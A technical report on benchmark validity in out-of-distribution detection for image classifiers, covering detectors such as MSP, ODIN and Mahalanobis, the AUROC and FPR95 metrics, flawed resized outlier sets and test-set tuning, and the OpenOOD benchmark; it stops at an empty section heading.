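# Benchmark validity and reproducibility in out-of-distribution detection research

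## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a test attached to a trained classifier that flags inputs belonging to none of the classifier's classes. Inputs that do belong to one of the classes are in-distribution (ID), and a good detector lets them through. Image classifiers need a detector because they have no built-in way to abstain. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, will give one of those ten labels to a picture of an apple, and it may do so with high confidence. Depending on the application, a person may review a flagged input, a machine may move into a safe state, or the system may withhold its prediction.

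A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score $S(x)$ is a number computed for each input $x$, high for inputs that look familiar and low for the rest. The threshold $\lambda$ turns it into a decision:

$$x \text{ passes as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad x \text{ is flagged as OOD if } S(x) < \lambda .$$

Raising $\lambda$ catches more outliers and throws away more good inputs. Lowering it does the reverse.

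*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a benchmark for about forty detection methods, defines an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true label lies outside the classifier's label set. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which an image is OOD only if it shows no object from any training class, even in the background. If the training classes include airplanes but not sky, a photograph labelled "sky" with an airplane in one corner is OOD under the first definition but not the second. A classifier that responds to the airplane has made no mistake, so the stricter definition is fairer for scoring detectors, and the rest of this report uses it.

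Zhang and colleagues also give the task a formal objective, open space risk, which is the fraction of accepted inputs that come from the outlier distribution. This is a poor target on its own, because a detector that accepts only a few unmistakable ID images and rejects everything else has zero risk but is useless. Benchmarks report AUROC and FPR95, which also account for the ID inputs that a detector wrongly rejects.

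### The maximum softmax probability baseline

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit $o_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the simplest detector takes the largest of them as its score:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c(x).$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, presented at ICLR in 2017. MSP is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, so with three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the score is 0.94. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP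 as "nontrivial to surpass".

Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that softmax probabilities are bad measures of confidence. When they fed random Gaussian noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted class was 91%. But they argued that a detector only needs outliers to score lower than familiar inputs, even if the probabilities are wrong, and the outliers generally did score lower.

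Their tests covered images, text and speech. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, so chance is 50%. The baseline was weakest where the outliers most resembled the training data. A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95% against scene photographs from the SUN dataset, and the same architecture trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 reached 91%. A small network trained on the MNIST digits reached 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets, but only 85% against letters in printed typefaces. In text, a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects reached 75% with five other subjects as outliers. A part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles reached 80% against tweets and 61% against weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

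The same paper also used MSP to predict which of a classifier's answers on ordinary test images are wrong, and it reached 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. This problem overlaps with OOD detection because an ID image that the network misclassifies tends to have a low score. An OOD detector that flags such an image is marked wrong, even though the warning may be sensible. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not settle how to treat these images. One passage of the paper counts only correctly classified test images as ID, while another counts all test images, which makes the test harder.

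### The detectors that followed

Most later detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a different score from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Their formulas often use the logit vector $o$ and the feature vector $h$, which contains the activations of the layer just before the logits. The network computes $o = W^\top h + b$.

Several scores need only the logits. Temperature scaling, a technique for calibrating probabilities, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax and then takes the maximum as before. ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, adds a second step. It nudges every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the softmax score,

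$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right),$$

and scores the altered image $\tilde{x}$, on the observation that the nudge tends to lift ID images more than outliers. The maximum logit score is simply $\max_c o_c$, and the energy score is $\log \sum_c e^{o_c}$, the logarithm of the denominator of the softmax. Both retain something that MSP discards. Logits of 12, 9 and 8 give exactly the same softmax probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so MSP cannot separate the two inputs, whereas their maximum logits are 12 and 4.

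Other scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), fits a Gaussian to each class, with mean $\hat\mu_c$ and a covariance $\hat\Sigma$ common to all classes, and takes the distance to the nearest class:

$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x), \qquad d_c(x) = (h-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h-\hat\mu_c).$$

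The original version also adds noise to the input and combines several layers of the network, with weights from a logistic regression. Bitterwolf and colleagues test the simpler version above. Relative Mahalanobis distance, from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), fits one more Gaussian to all training images regardless of class and subtracts the distance to it, $S(x) = -\min_c\,(d_c(x) - d_0(x))$. It was designed to better detect outliers that resemble the training classes, and the paper reports gains over the plain version of up to 15% AUROC on genomic data. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that the plain distance still performs poorly on such outliers in the OpenOOD benchmark.

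KNN (k-nearest neighbours) makes no Gaussian assumption. It rescales the feature vector to length one and uses the negative distance to its $K$-th nearest neighbour among the training images as the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues used $K = 1000$ in their tests. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. Training features lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace, and ViM uses the length of $h^{\perp}$, the component of $h$ orthogonal to it, to compute an additional logit $o_0 = \alpha \lVert h^{\perp} \rVert$. The constant $\alpha$ brings this virtual logit to the scale of the real ones. The score is minus the softmax probability of the extra class.

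ReAct and ASH edit the activations before the network computes its logits. ReAct caps every feature at a limit $r$, so that $\bar h = \min(h, r)$, and computes the energy score from the result. ASH removes a large portion of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. Outlier exposure is the only method in this list that changes the training. The classifier trains on auxiliary outlier images alongside its normal training data and learns, with supervision, to treat the outliers as unfamiliar.

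MSP, maximum logit and energy have no settings to adjust. ODIN has two ($T$ and $\varepsilon$), KNN has $K$, ViM has the size of its subspace, and ReAct has its cap. Authors can use any of these settings, deliberately or not, to fit a method to the test data.

### AUROC and FPR95 worked by hand

Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. To simplify the arithmetic, both give the ID images identical scores.

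| Images | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| 20 ID, detectors A and B | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 |
| 10 OOD, detector A | 0.94, 0.78, 0.72, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
| 10 OOD, detector B | 0.79, 0.78, 0.74, 0.72, 0.68, 0.66, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. A tie would count as half. The 20 ID images and 10 OOD images make 200 pairs. For detector A, 5 ID images score above the outlier at 0.94, and 15, 16 and 18 score above the outliers at 0.78, 0.72 and 0.60. The count is 19 for each of the next three outliers and 20 for each of the last three. The sum is 5 + 15 + 16 + 18 + 57 + 60 = 171, so AUROC is 171/200, or 85.5%. Detector B's counts are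 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 17, 18, 19, 19 and 19, which also add up to 171, so the two detectors have the same AUROC.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images. Here 95% means 19 of 20, so the threshold is 0.55. Detector A has four outliers at or above 0.55, for an FPR95 of 40%, and Detector B has seven, for an FPR95 of 70%. Lower is better, so A is clearly better on this measure. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 depends on how the outliers compare with the least confident ID images, so a paper can show a large gain on one measure and a small gain on the other.

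Many papers also report a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). It depends on the relative size of the two test sets, so scores are hard to compare across outlier sets of different sizes. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's comparison of CIFAR-10 with SUN, a detector that guessed at random would have had an AUPR of 33% with the ID images as the positive class and 67% with the outliers as the positive class.

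### Which class counts as positive

The false positive rate (FPR) depends on which class is treated as positive, and researchers have not agreed on which to use. Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positive. Bitterwolf and colleagues do the same and, as in the calculation above, define FPR as the fraction of OOD inputs falsely accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as their precedent, although Hendrycks and Gimpel report precision-recall results with each class as positive.

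AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD is the positive class, because if $S$ is the score of an ID image and $E$ that of an outlier, the probability that $S > E$ equals the probability that $-E > -S$. FPR95 can change. With OOD as the positive class, the threshold must catch 95% of the outliers, and the false positives are the ID images flagged along with them. The example has only ten outliers, so the threshold must catch all of them. To catch its outlier at 0.94, detector A must also flag the 15 ID images that score below it, which gives an FPR95 of 75%. Detector B needs a threshold just above 0.79, which flags five ID images, or 25%. Detector A therefore has the better FPR95 when ID is the positive class (40% against 70%) and the worse one when OOD is (75% against 25%), although the scores and AUROC are the same.

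The choice of positive class also matters when some of the supposed outliers show a training class. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every true outlier below every ID image, but 20% of the outliers in the test set are really ID images with ordinary ID scores. With ID as positive, 95% of the mislabelled images are accepted as ID, so FPR95 is 19%. With OOD as positive, the detector must flag 95% of the outlier set. True outliers make up only 80% of that set, so the detector must also flag three quarters of the mislabelled images. The same threshold flags three quarters of the real ID images, so FPR95 is 75%. AUROC is 90% either way.

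There is also a practical argument for the ID-positive convention. Whoever deploys a classifier has ID images and can set the threshold from them, but setting a threshold that catches 95% of outliers requires a sample of the outliers the classifier will encounter. From here on, ID is the positive class, and FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Figures that use the other convention need a label.

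### Two kinds of shift, and near and far outliers

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, it shows a new class, such as a car given to an animal classifier. Under covariate shift, it shows a known class that looks different, such as a blurred dog or a drawing of a dog. Most benchmarks require a detector to flag only semantic shift. In full-spectrum detection, the test set also includes covariate-shifted images of known classes, which the detector should not flag. For ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class dataset that most large-scale benchmarks are based on, Zhang and colleagues draw these images from corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles such as renditions, and a re-collected version of the original test set.

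Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline predates this distinction, and they used OOD to mean any example from a different distribution. In one of their text experiments, they trained a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews and treated reviews of other products as outliers. A product review is still favourable or unfavourable, so in today's benchmarks this would be a covariate shift, and the 95% AUROC that the paper reports as a success would count as a failure to generalise.

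Benchmarks also divide outliers by difficulty into near-OOD sets, which are hard to tell from the training classes, and far-OOD sets, which are easy. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, are near because they also show specific objects, while digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far. ImageNet-1K's classes are too many and too varied for sorting by meaning to work, so for that dataset they group outlier sets by how well detectors perform on them. Near-OOD then consists of SSB-hard, which comes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one. Far-OOD consists of iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. The finding that near-OOD is harder is more informative on CIFAR than on ImageNet, where it is partly true by construction because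 measured difficulty defines the groups.

### What a valid comparison needs

The images used as outliers must not show any of the training classes. If one does, a detector that recognises the object is marked wrong for treating the image as in-distribution, and this happens more often the better the classifier is. The problem is large for ImageNet, where more than half of the images in some popular outlier sets turned out to contain a training class.

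Researchers must choose a method's settings without using the test outliers. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images held out from each outlier set in the test, and Zhang and colleagues list several other methods with the same flaw. Their remedy is a separate validation set whose classes never occur among the test outliers. Similarly, the training images for outlier exposure must not share classes with the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD the two sets did share classes, and according to its successors this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

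Detectors should be compared on the same classifier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied plain MSP to 26 ImageNet classifiers, its average FPR95 on NINCO ranged from 47.2% to 78.8%. A new detector on a strong classifier can therefore beat an old one on a weak classifier even if the new detector is no better.

One outlier set is too few to evaluate a detector, and an average over many classes can hide failures on some of them. The best combination in the same tests was Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Its mean FPR95 over NINCO's 64 classes was 27.5%, but it accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, apparently because the classifier identified them as sea lions.

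Training adds noise, since two runs of the same recipe produce different networks. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 84.2% for the Mahalanobis detector and 82.9% for ODIN, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.9 points. A paper that used one training run per detector could easily have ranked them the other way. The first version of OpenOOD relied on single runs. Version 1.5 uses three for its smaller benchmarks, but it still scores one network per method on ImageNet-1K, where training takes a lot of compute.

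## ODIN and the resized image sets of 2017

Many researchers working with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tested their detectors on the outlier images that Liang and colleagues put together for ODIN in 2017. In *CSI*, a paper on a contrastive detector, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) still described these images as among the most popular benchmark sets. Two faults in the protocol make detectors look better than they are. Resizing left traces in the images that a detector can pick up without recognising anything in the picture. Liang and colleagues also chose ODIN's settings using samples of the same outliers they tested it on.

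### How ODIN works

ODIN computes the maximum softmax probability after two changes, a very high temperature and a small nudge to the input. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ of 1000 makes all the class probabilities nearly equal, but it also changes which images score higher than others. Liang and colleagues explain why by expanding the softmax in powers of $1/T$. With $C$ classes, and $\Delta_c$ for the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class $c$, the score at high temperature is approximately

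$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{C - \frac{1}{T}\sum_c \Delta_c + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_c \Delta_c^2}.$$

The first sum raises the score when the gaps between the largest logit and the others are large, which happens more often for ID images. The second sum lowers the score when some of the gaps are very large, and this affects ID images more because their gaps tend to be uneven. For a photograph of a dog, the "cat" logit is close to the "dog" logit and the "truck" logit is far below both, while the losing logits of an outlier tend to lie close together. A high temperature makes the second sum negligible, leaving only the average gap.

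Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 10, 9 and 0 and an outlier has logits of 3, 1 and 1. Their MSP scores are 0.73 and 0.79, so MSP ranks the outlier as more familiar. At a temperature of 1000 the scores are 0.3346 and 0.3338, so the dog ranks higher. Liang and colleagues found that the benefit of raising the temperature levelled off above about 100, and they prove that the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ grows.

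To first order, a nudge of size $\varepsilon$ changes the score as follows, where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image:

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T)\rVert_1 ,$$

so an image gains more if its score is more sensitive to its pixels. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, ID images had larger gradients than most outliers, even when both started from the same softmax score. The nudge therefore pulls apart images that the temperature alone leaves tied. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

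### The outlier sets and the headline result

CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, so Liang and colleagues had to reduce their outliers to that size. They took 10,000 test images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes, and 10,000 from LSUN, which has ten scene classes. They made a cropped set from each collection by cutting a random 32 × 32 patch from every image, and a resized set by shrinking the whole image. They also used 8,925 shrunken scene images from iSUN and two sets of random noise.

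The paper's abstract reports the result for a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of the layers before it. With CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. The table shows FPR95 (in %) on the photographic sets, first for MSP and then for ODIN.

| Outlier set | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet |
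|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
| iSUN, resized | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 82.7 → 57.3 |

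ODIN performed better in every comparison, but its margin depended on the network. On the Wide ResNet, a residual network with fewer, wider layers, ODIN improved AUROC for CIFAR-10 by only 1.1 to 1.5 points on these sets, although this network was the better classifier of the two.

The gain also shrank when the outliers resembled the training images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 81.8% to 81.4%. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2%, but AUROC rose by less than a point. Liang and colleagues also trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. In that test, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%. The paper reports these results in its appendices.

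Liang and colleagues attributed the pattern to similarity between the image sets, using maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between them. The cropped sets were far from CIFAR-100, at 0.41 and 0.43, while the resized sets were much closer, at 0.09 to 0.12. The smallest distance, 0.06, was between the 20 held-out classes and the other 80. By this measure, the resized sets looked like a reasonably demanding test.

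### What the resizing did to the images

The resized pictures were damaged. Cho, Seol and Lee (2021), in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*, attribute the damage to subsampling. Subsampling a picture from 256 pixels across to 32 keeps one pixel in eight along each side and discards the rest instead of averaging them. Neighbouring pixels in the small picture therefore come from points far apart in the original, and fine texture turns into speckle. Cho and colleagues say that even people find the result hard to make out.

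Tack and colleagues showed that this speckle is enough to detect the images. They proposed a score that involves no neural network at all. It starts from the total variation of an image, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixel values,

$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} (x_i - x_j)^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. The smoothness score is the distance between this number and its average over the $M$ training images:

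$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \left|\,\text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{TV}(x_m)\right| .$$

A high score indicates an outlier, whether the image is rougher or smoother than usual. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on resized LSUN and 90.5% on resized Tiny ImageNet. MSP on the DenseNet in the ODIN paper reached 95.4% and 94.1% on these sets. On resized LSUN, a trained classifier did no better than a formula that uses no information about what the images show.

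The smoothness score also reached 85.9% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with no resizing fault reported in this literature. An outlier set can therefore differ from CIFAR in simple pixel statistics without a processing error, so a high score on SVHN is weak evidence that a detector recognises new classes. The smoothness score was close to chance on CIFAR-100, at 52.1%.

Tack and colleagues then built replacements with a resizing function that interpolates between pixels. For LSUN they drew 1,000 training images from each of the ten scene classes. For ImageNet they drew 10,000 images from a 30-class subset, after removing four classes to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. The smoothness score fell to 44.1% on the new LSUN set and 52.8% on the new ImageNet set. The source pictures changed along with the resizing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. But choosing different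 scene photographs is unlikely to lower a smoothness-based score from 96% to below chance.

Detectors that do use a network also scored lower on the new sets. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, the 2018 paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector, reports results for a ResNet-34 (a residual network with 34 layers) on the original sets. Its text does not mention resizing, but its AUROCs for MSP on a DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as ID, 94.1% on Tiny ImageNet and 95.4% on LSUN, match those for the resized images in the ODIN paper. Cho and colleagues tested the same detectors on a ResNet-34 with the new sets. The table gives AUROC in %, with CIFAR-10 as ID.

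| Detector | Tiny ImageNet, 2017 set | LSUN, 2017 set | ImageNet, new set | LSUN, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score (no network) | 90.5 | 95.7 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| MSP | 91.0 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| ODIN | 94.0 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 87.9 |

ODIN leads MSP by about three points on the 2017 sets and is slightly behind on the new ones. The Mahalanobis detector stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from more than eight points to about three. The networks in the two papers were trained separately, and Cho and colleagues do not state their ODIN settings. The figures on the 2017 sets also come from detectors tuned on the test outliers, so the resizing accounts for only part of the difference.

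Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, isolated the effect of the resizing method by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test images in four ways. They expected nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies the closest original pixel, to come closest to the 2017 set. The other three methods, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos, take weighted averages of the surrounding pixels. They compared MSP, the energy score, a detector based on Gram matrices (which measures how far a network's internal activations deviate from their usual pattern) and their own detector, which classifies each image relative to randomly chosen training images. They did not test ODIN.

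With CIFAR-10 as ID, the Gram matrix detector had an FPR95 of 1.8% on the nearest-neighbour images and between 46.2% and 49.0% on the other three versions. It ranked first on the nearest-neighbour images and last on the bicubic and Lanczos ones. MSP changed much less, from 41.5% to between 45.3% and 47.8%. The energy score's FPR95 was about 13 points lower than MSP's on all four versions, so its advantage on CIFAR-10 did not depend on the speckle.

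On CIFAR-100, the resizing method changed whether the energy score or MSP did better. On the nearest-neighbour images, the energy score had an FPR95 of 52.4%, against 69.0% for MSP. With bicubic resizing, the energy score had 83.3% and MSP 84.0%, and with bilinear resizing the energy score was worse, at 84.9% against 80.0%. Anirudh and Thiagarajan's detector came first in all the smoother versions for both datasets, although its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 also rose, from 51.1% to over 70%. A method may therefore do well on the 2017 images because it is sensitive to speckle. This sensitivity helps some detectors more than others, so subtracting a fixed number of points from old results would not correct them.

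### Settings chosen on the test outliers

For each outlier set, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 randomly chosen images. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95, and reported results on the remaining images. The test images were new to the detector, but they came from the same collection as the tuning images and had been processed in the same way. They therefore compared the best of 210 ODIN variants for each set with MSP's single fixed score. Someone who deploys a classifier cannot repeat this procedure without knowing in advance which outliers will turn up.

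The chosen settings depended closely on the outliers. For cropped LSUN, the best $\varepsilon$ was zero, meaning no nudge, on all three networks trained on CIFAR-10. On the same three networks trained on CIFAR-100, it was 0.0038, close to the top of the range. When the outliers were the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, the search chose a temperature of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0002 or less, which makes ODIN almost identical to MSP. So the high temperature that defines ODIN was not the best choice for the outliers most similar to the training images.

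The description of the search is also incomplete. The 21 candidates are multiples of 0.0002, but the settings listed for the Wide ResNet include 0.0005 and 0.0011, which the published procedure could not produce.

Liang and colleagues argued that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant", and they tested this on CIFAR-10 by tuning on one outlier set and evaluating on another. On resized Tiny ImageNet, the DenseNet had an FPR95 of 7.5% with settings from any of six sets and 14.9% with settings from cropped LSUN. The Wide ResNet's FPR95 ranged from 25.5% to 32.9%, compared with 45.6% for MSP. ODIN kept most of its lead in these tests, so the tuning does not explain the whole gain. But none of the seven tuning sets consisted of images that resemble CIFAR. Three had gone through the faulty resizing, two were cropped patches and two were pure noise.

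The original Mahalanobis detector had more parameters to fit, because it needed a weight for each layer as well as a noise size. The validation set held 1,000 images for each pairing of ID and outlier sets. The layer weights came from a logistic regression trained on these images, with ID images labelled positive and outliers negative. This regression is in effect a small supervised classifier that separates CIFAR from one particular outlier set.

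Most of the detector's advantage over ODIN came from these fitted parts. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, much worse than ODIN's 13.4%. Adding the input noise lowered it to 7.7%, combining layers without the noise lowered it to 8.6%, and doing both lowered it to 3.6%.

### How much the scores fall without the test outliers

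The Mahalanobis paper, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, objected to ODIN's tuning because the outliers are often unknown beforehand, but it used the same kind of tuning for its own main comparison. In a second set of results, it tuned both detectors without outliers, using ID images and adversarial versions of them, which contain small changes designed to make the classifier fail. The table shows FPR95 (in %) on the ResNet-34 under both procedures.

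| ID and outlier sets | MSP | ODIN, tuned on outliers | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.5 | 13.4 | 59.7 | 3.6 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 55.3 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 54.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 79.7 | 37.3 | 87.8 | 8.1 | 58.1 |
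| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 79.6 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 9.1 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 81.2 | 54.4 | 68.4 | 9.1 | 43.4 |

The introduction of the 2018 paper highlights the last row, where the share of LSUN images detected rose from 45.6% with ODIN to 90.9% with the Mahalanobis detector. With adversarial tuning, ODIN detected 31.6% and the Mahalanobis detector 56.6%. On SVHN with CIFAR-100 as ID, ODIN had a lower AUROC than MSP (72.0% against 79.5%).

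The losses were smaller on the DenseNet. Across the twelve combinations of two networks, two CIFAR datasets and three outlier sets, the published FPR95 averages 65.9% for MSP. ODIN averages 31.7% with outlier tuning and 47.3% with adversarial tuning, so a little under half of its lead over MSP came from access to the test outliers. The Mahalanobis detector averages 7.5% with outlier tuning and 19.9% with adversarial tuning, and loses about a fifth of its lead.

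These estimates cover only one substitute, adversarial images, and other validation images might lead to better or worse settings. The remaining lead is also still too large, because eight of the twelve combinations use the damaged images. The later OpenOOD benchmark uses separate validation outliers instead.

### Continued use of the 2017 sets

The 2017 sets stayed in use after both problems were known. Anirudh and Thiagarajan, who ran the interpolation test, still reported their main CIFAR results on cropped and resized LSUN and on iSUN, along with Places365 (scenes), Textures and SVHN. They were following the protocol of earlier papers, which keeps results comparable but retains the flawed sets. They also ran their detector on SCOOD, a 2021 benchmark that removes the resizing artefacts and counts outlier images that show a known class as ID. On SCOOD, ODIN had an FPR95 of 52.0% with CIFAR-10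 as ID and 81.9% with CIFAR-100.

Their main results compare the 2017 sets with the others on the same network, a Wide ResNet. The table gives the average FPR95 (in %) for each group of three sets, calculated from the published rows.

| ID set | Outlier sets | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN, LSUN resized, LSUN cropped | 46.3 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365, Textures, SVHN | 55.8 | 46.7 |
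| CIFAR-100 | iSUN, LSUN resized, LSUN cropped | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365, Textures, SVHN | 83.6 | 83.9 |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN beats MSP by 21.6 points on the 2017 sets and 9.1 points on the others. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 11.9 points on the 2017 sets and has no lead on the others. ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was also more than three points below MSP's on both Places365 and Textures. Averaging over all six sets hides these differences, and the published average is also wrong. The paper gives a mean FPR95 of 42.7% for MSP on CIFAR-10, but the six rows above it average 51.0%.

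## OpenOOD: one protocol for all detectors

Anirudh and Thiagarajan kept the 2017 outlier sets for comparability, but earlier papers did not share a common test. The free code library OpenOOD provides one, with fixed datasets, trained classifiers and implementations of many detectors. Yang, Wang and colleagues described version 1 in *OpenOOD* (2022), and Zhang and colleagues followed with version 1.5 in June 2023.

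### How papers chose their tests

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. They drew each paper as a box, with one column for each ID dataset and coloured blocks for the outlier sets paired with it. The pattern of colours differs from box to box, which shows that the papers did not follow a common protocol. Hatching marks the papers that used unrealistic or faulty data, and Zhang and colleagues cite Tack and colleagues' work on the resized images for this problem. The survey does not count how many papers share a setting. According to Zhang and colleagues, test settings remained inconsistent after version 1 of OpenOOD came out.

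Zhang and colleagues name three pitfalls: confusing terminology, inconsistent datasets and erroneous practices. The terminology is confusing because OOD detection closely resembles open-set recognition, in which a classifier must also reject images of unknown classes. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as outliers. OOD researchers train on the whole dataset and take their outliers from elsewhere. Each group mostly compares its methods with its own, although a method built for one task can usually run on the other. The erroneous practices mostly involve using test outliers during training or tuning. ODIN's search over 210 settings is one case, and Zhang and colleagues also cite OpenGAN, a 2021 detector that trains a network to recognise outliers from their features.

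Yang and colleagues had listed other problems a year earlier. Some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Scores on some benchmarks were above 99%, so a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% meant little. Papers that used the same datasets could still preprocess the images differently.

### Version 1 and its faults

Version 1 had nine benchmarks and 35 methods. Four benchmarks came from OOD detection, with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as the ID sets, and four came from open-set recognition. The ninth, MVTec-AD, came from anomaly detection, where a system trains only on normal examples and must spot anything unusual. It contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Its training images have no class labels, so detectors that need a classifier cannot run on it. Yang and colleagues included it to check that their implementations of anomaly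 detectors worked.

OpenOOD concluded that simple preprocessing methods could reach the best scores, that post-hoc detectors were generally no worse than methods that need retraining, and that training on extra outlier images seemed unnecessary. All these results came from single training runs.

The conclusion about extra outlier images is harder to interpret. Version 1's training and test outliers had overlapping classes, which should have inflated the scores of methods that train on outliers. Removing the overlap in version 1.5 should not have helped these methods, yet outlier exposure then had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the methods tested on both CIFAR benchmarks. The two versions also differ in their outlier sets and number of training runs, so the reversal has no single clear cause.

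Results from the two versions are not comparable, even for the same detector and ID set. For ImageNet-1K, version 1.5 drops the handwritten digits and house numbers that Yang and colleagues used as far-OOD sets, and moves iNaturalist and OpenImage-O into the far-OOD group. It also treats OOD images as the positive class for FPR95, whereas Yang and colleagues used ID images.

### The version 1.5 protocol, step by step

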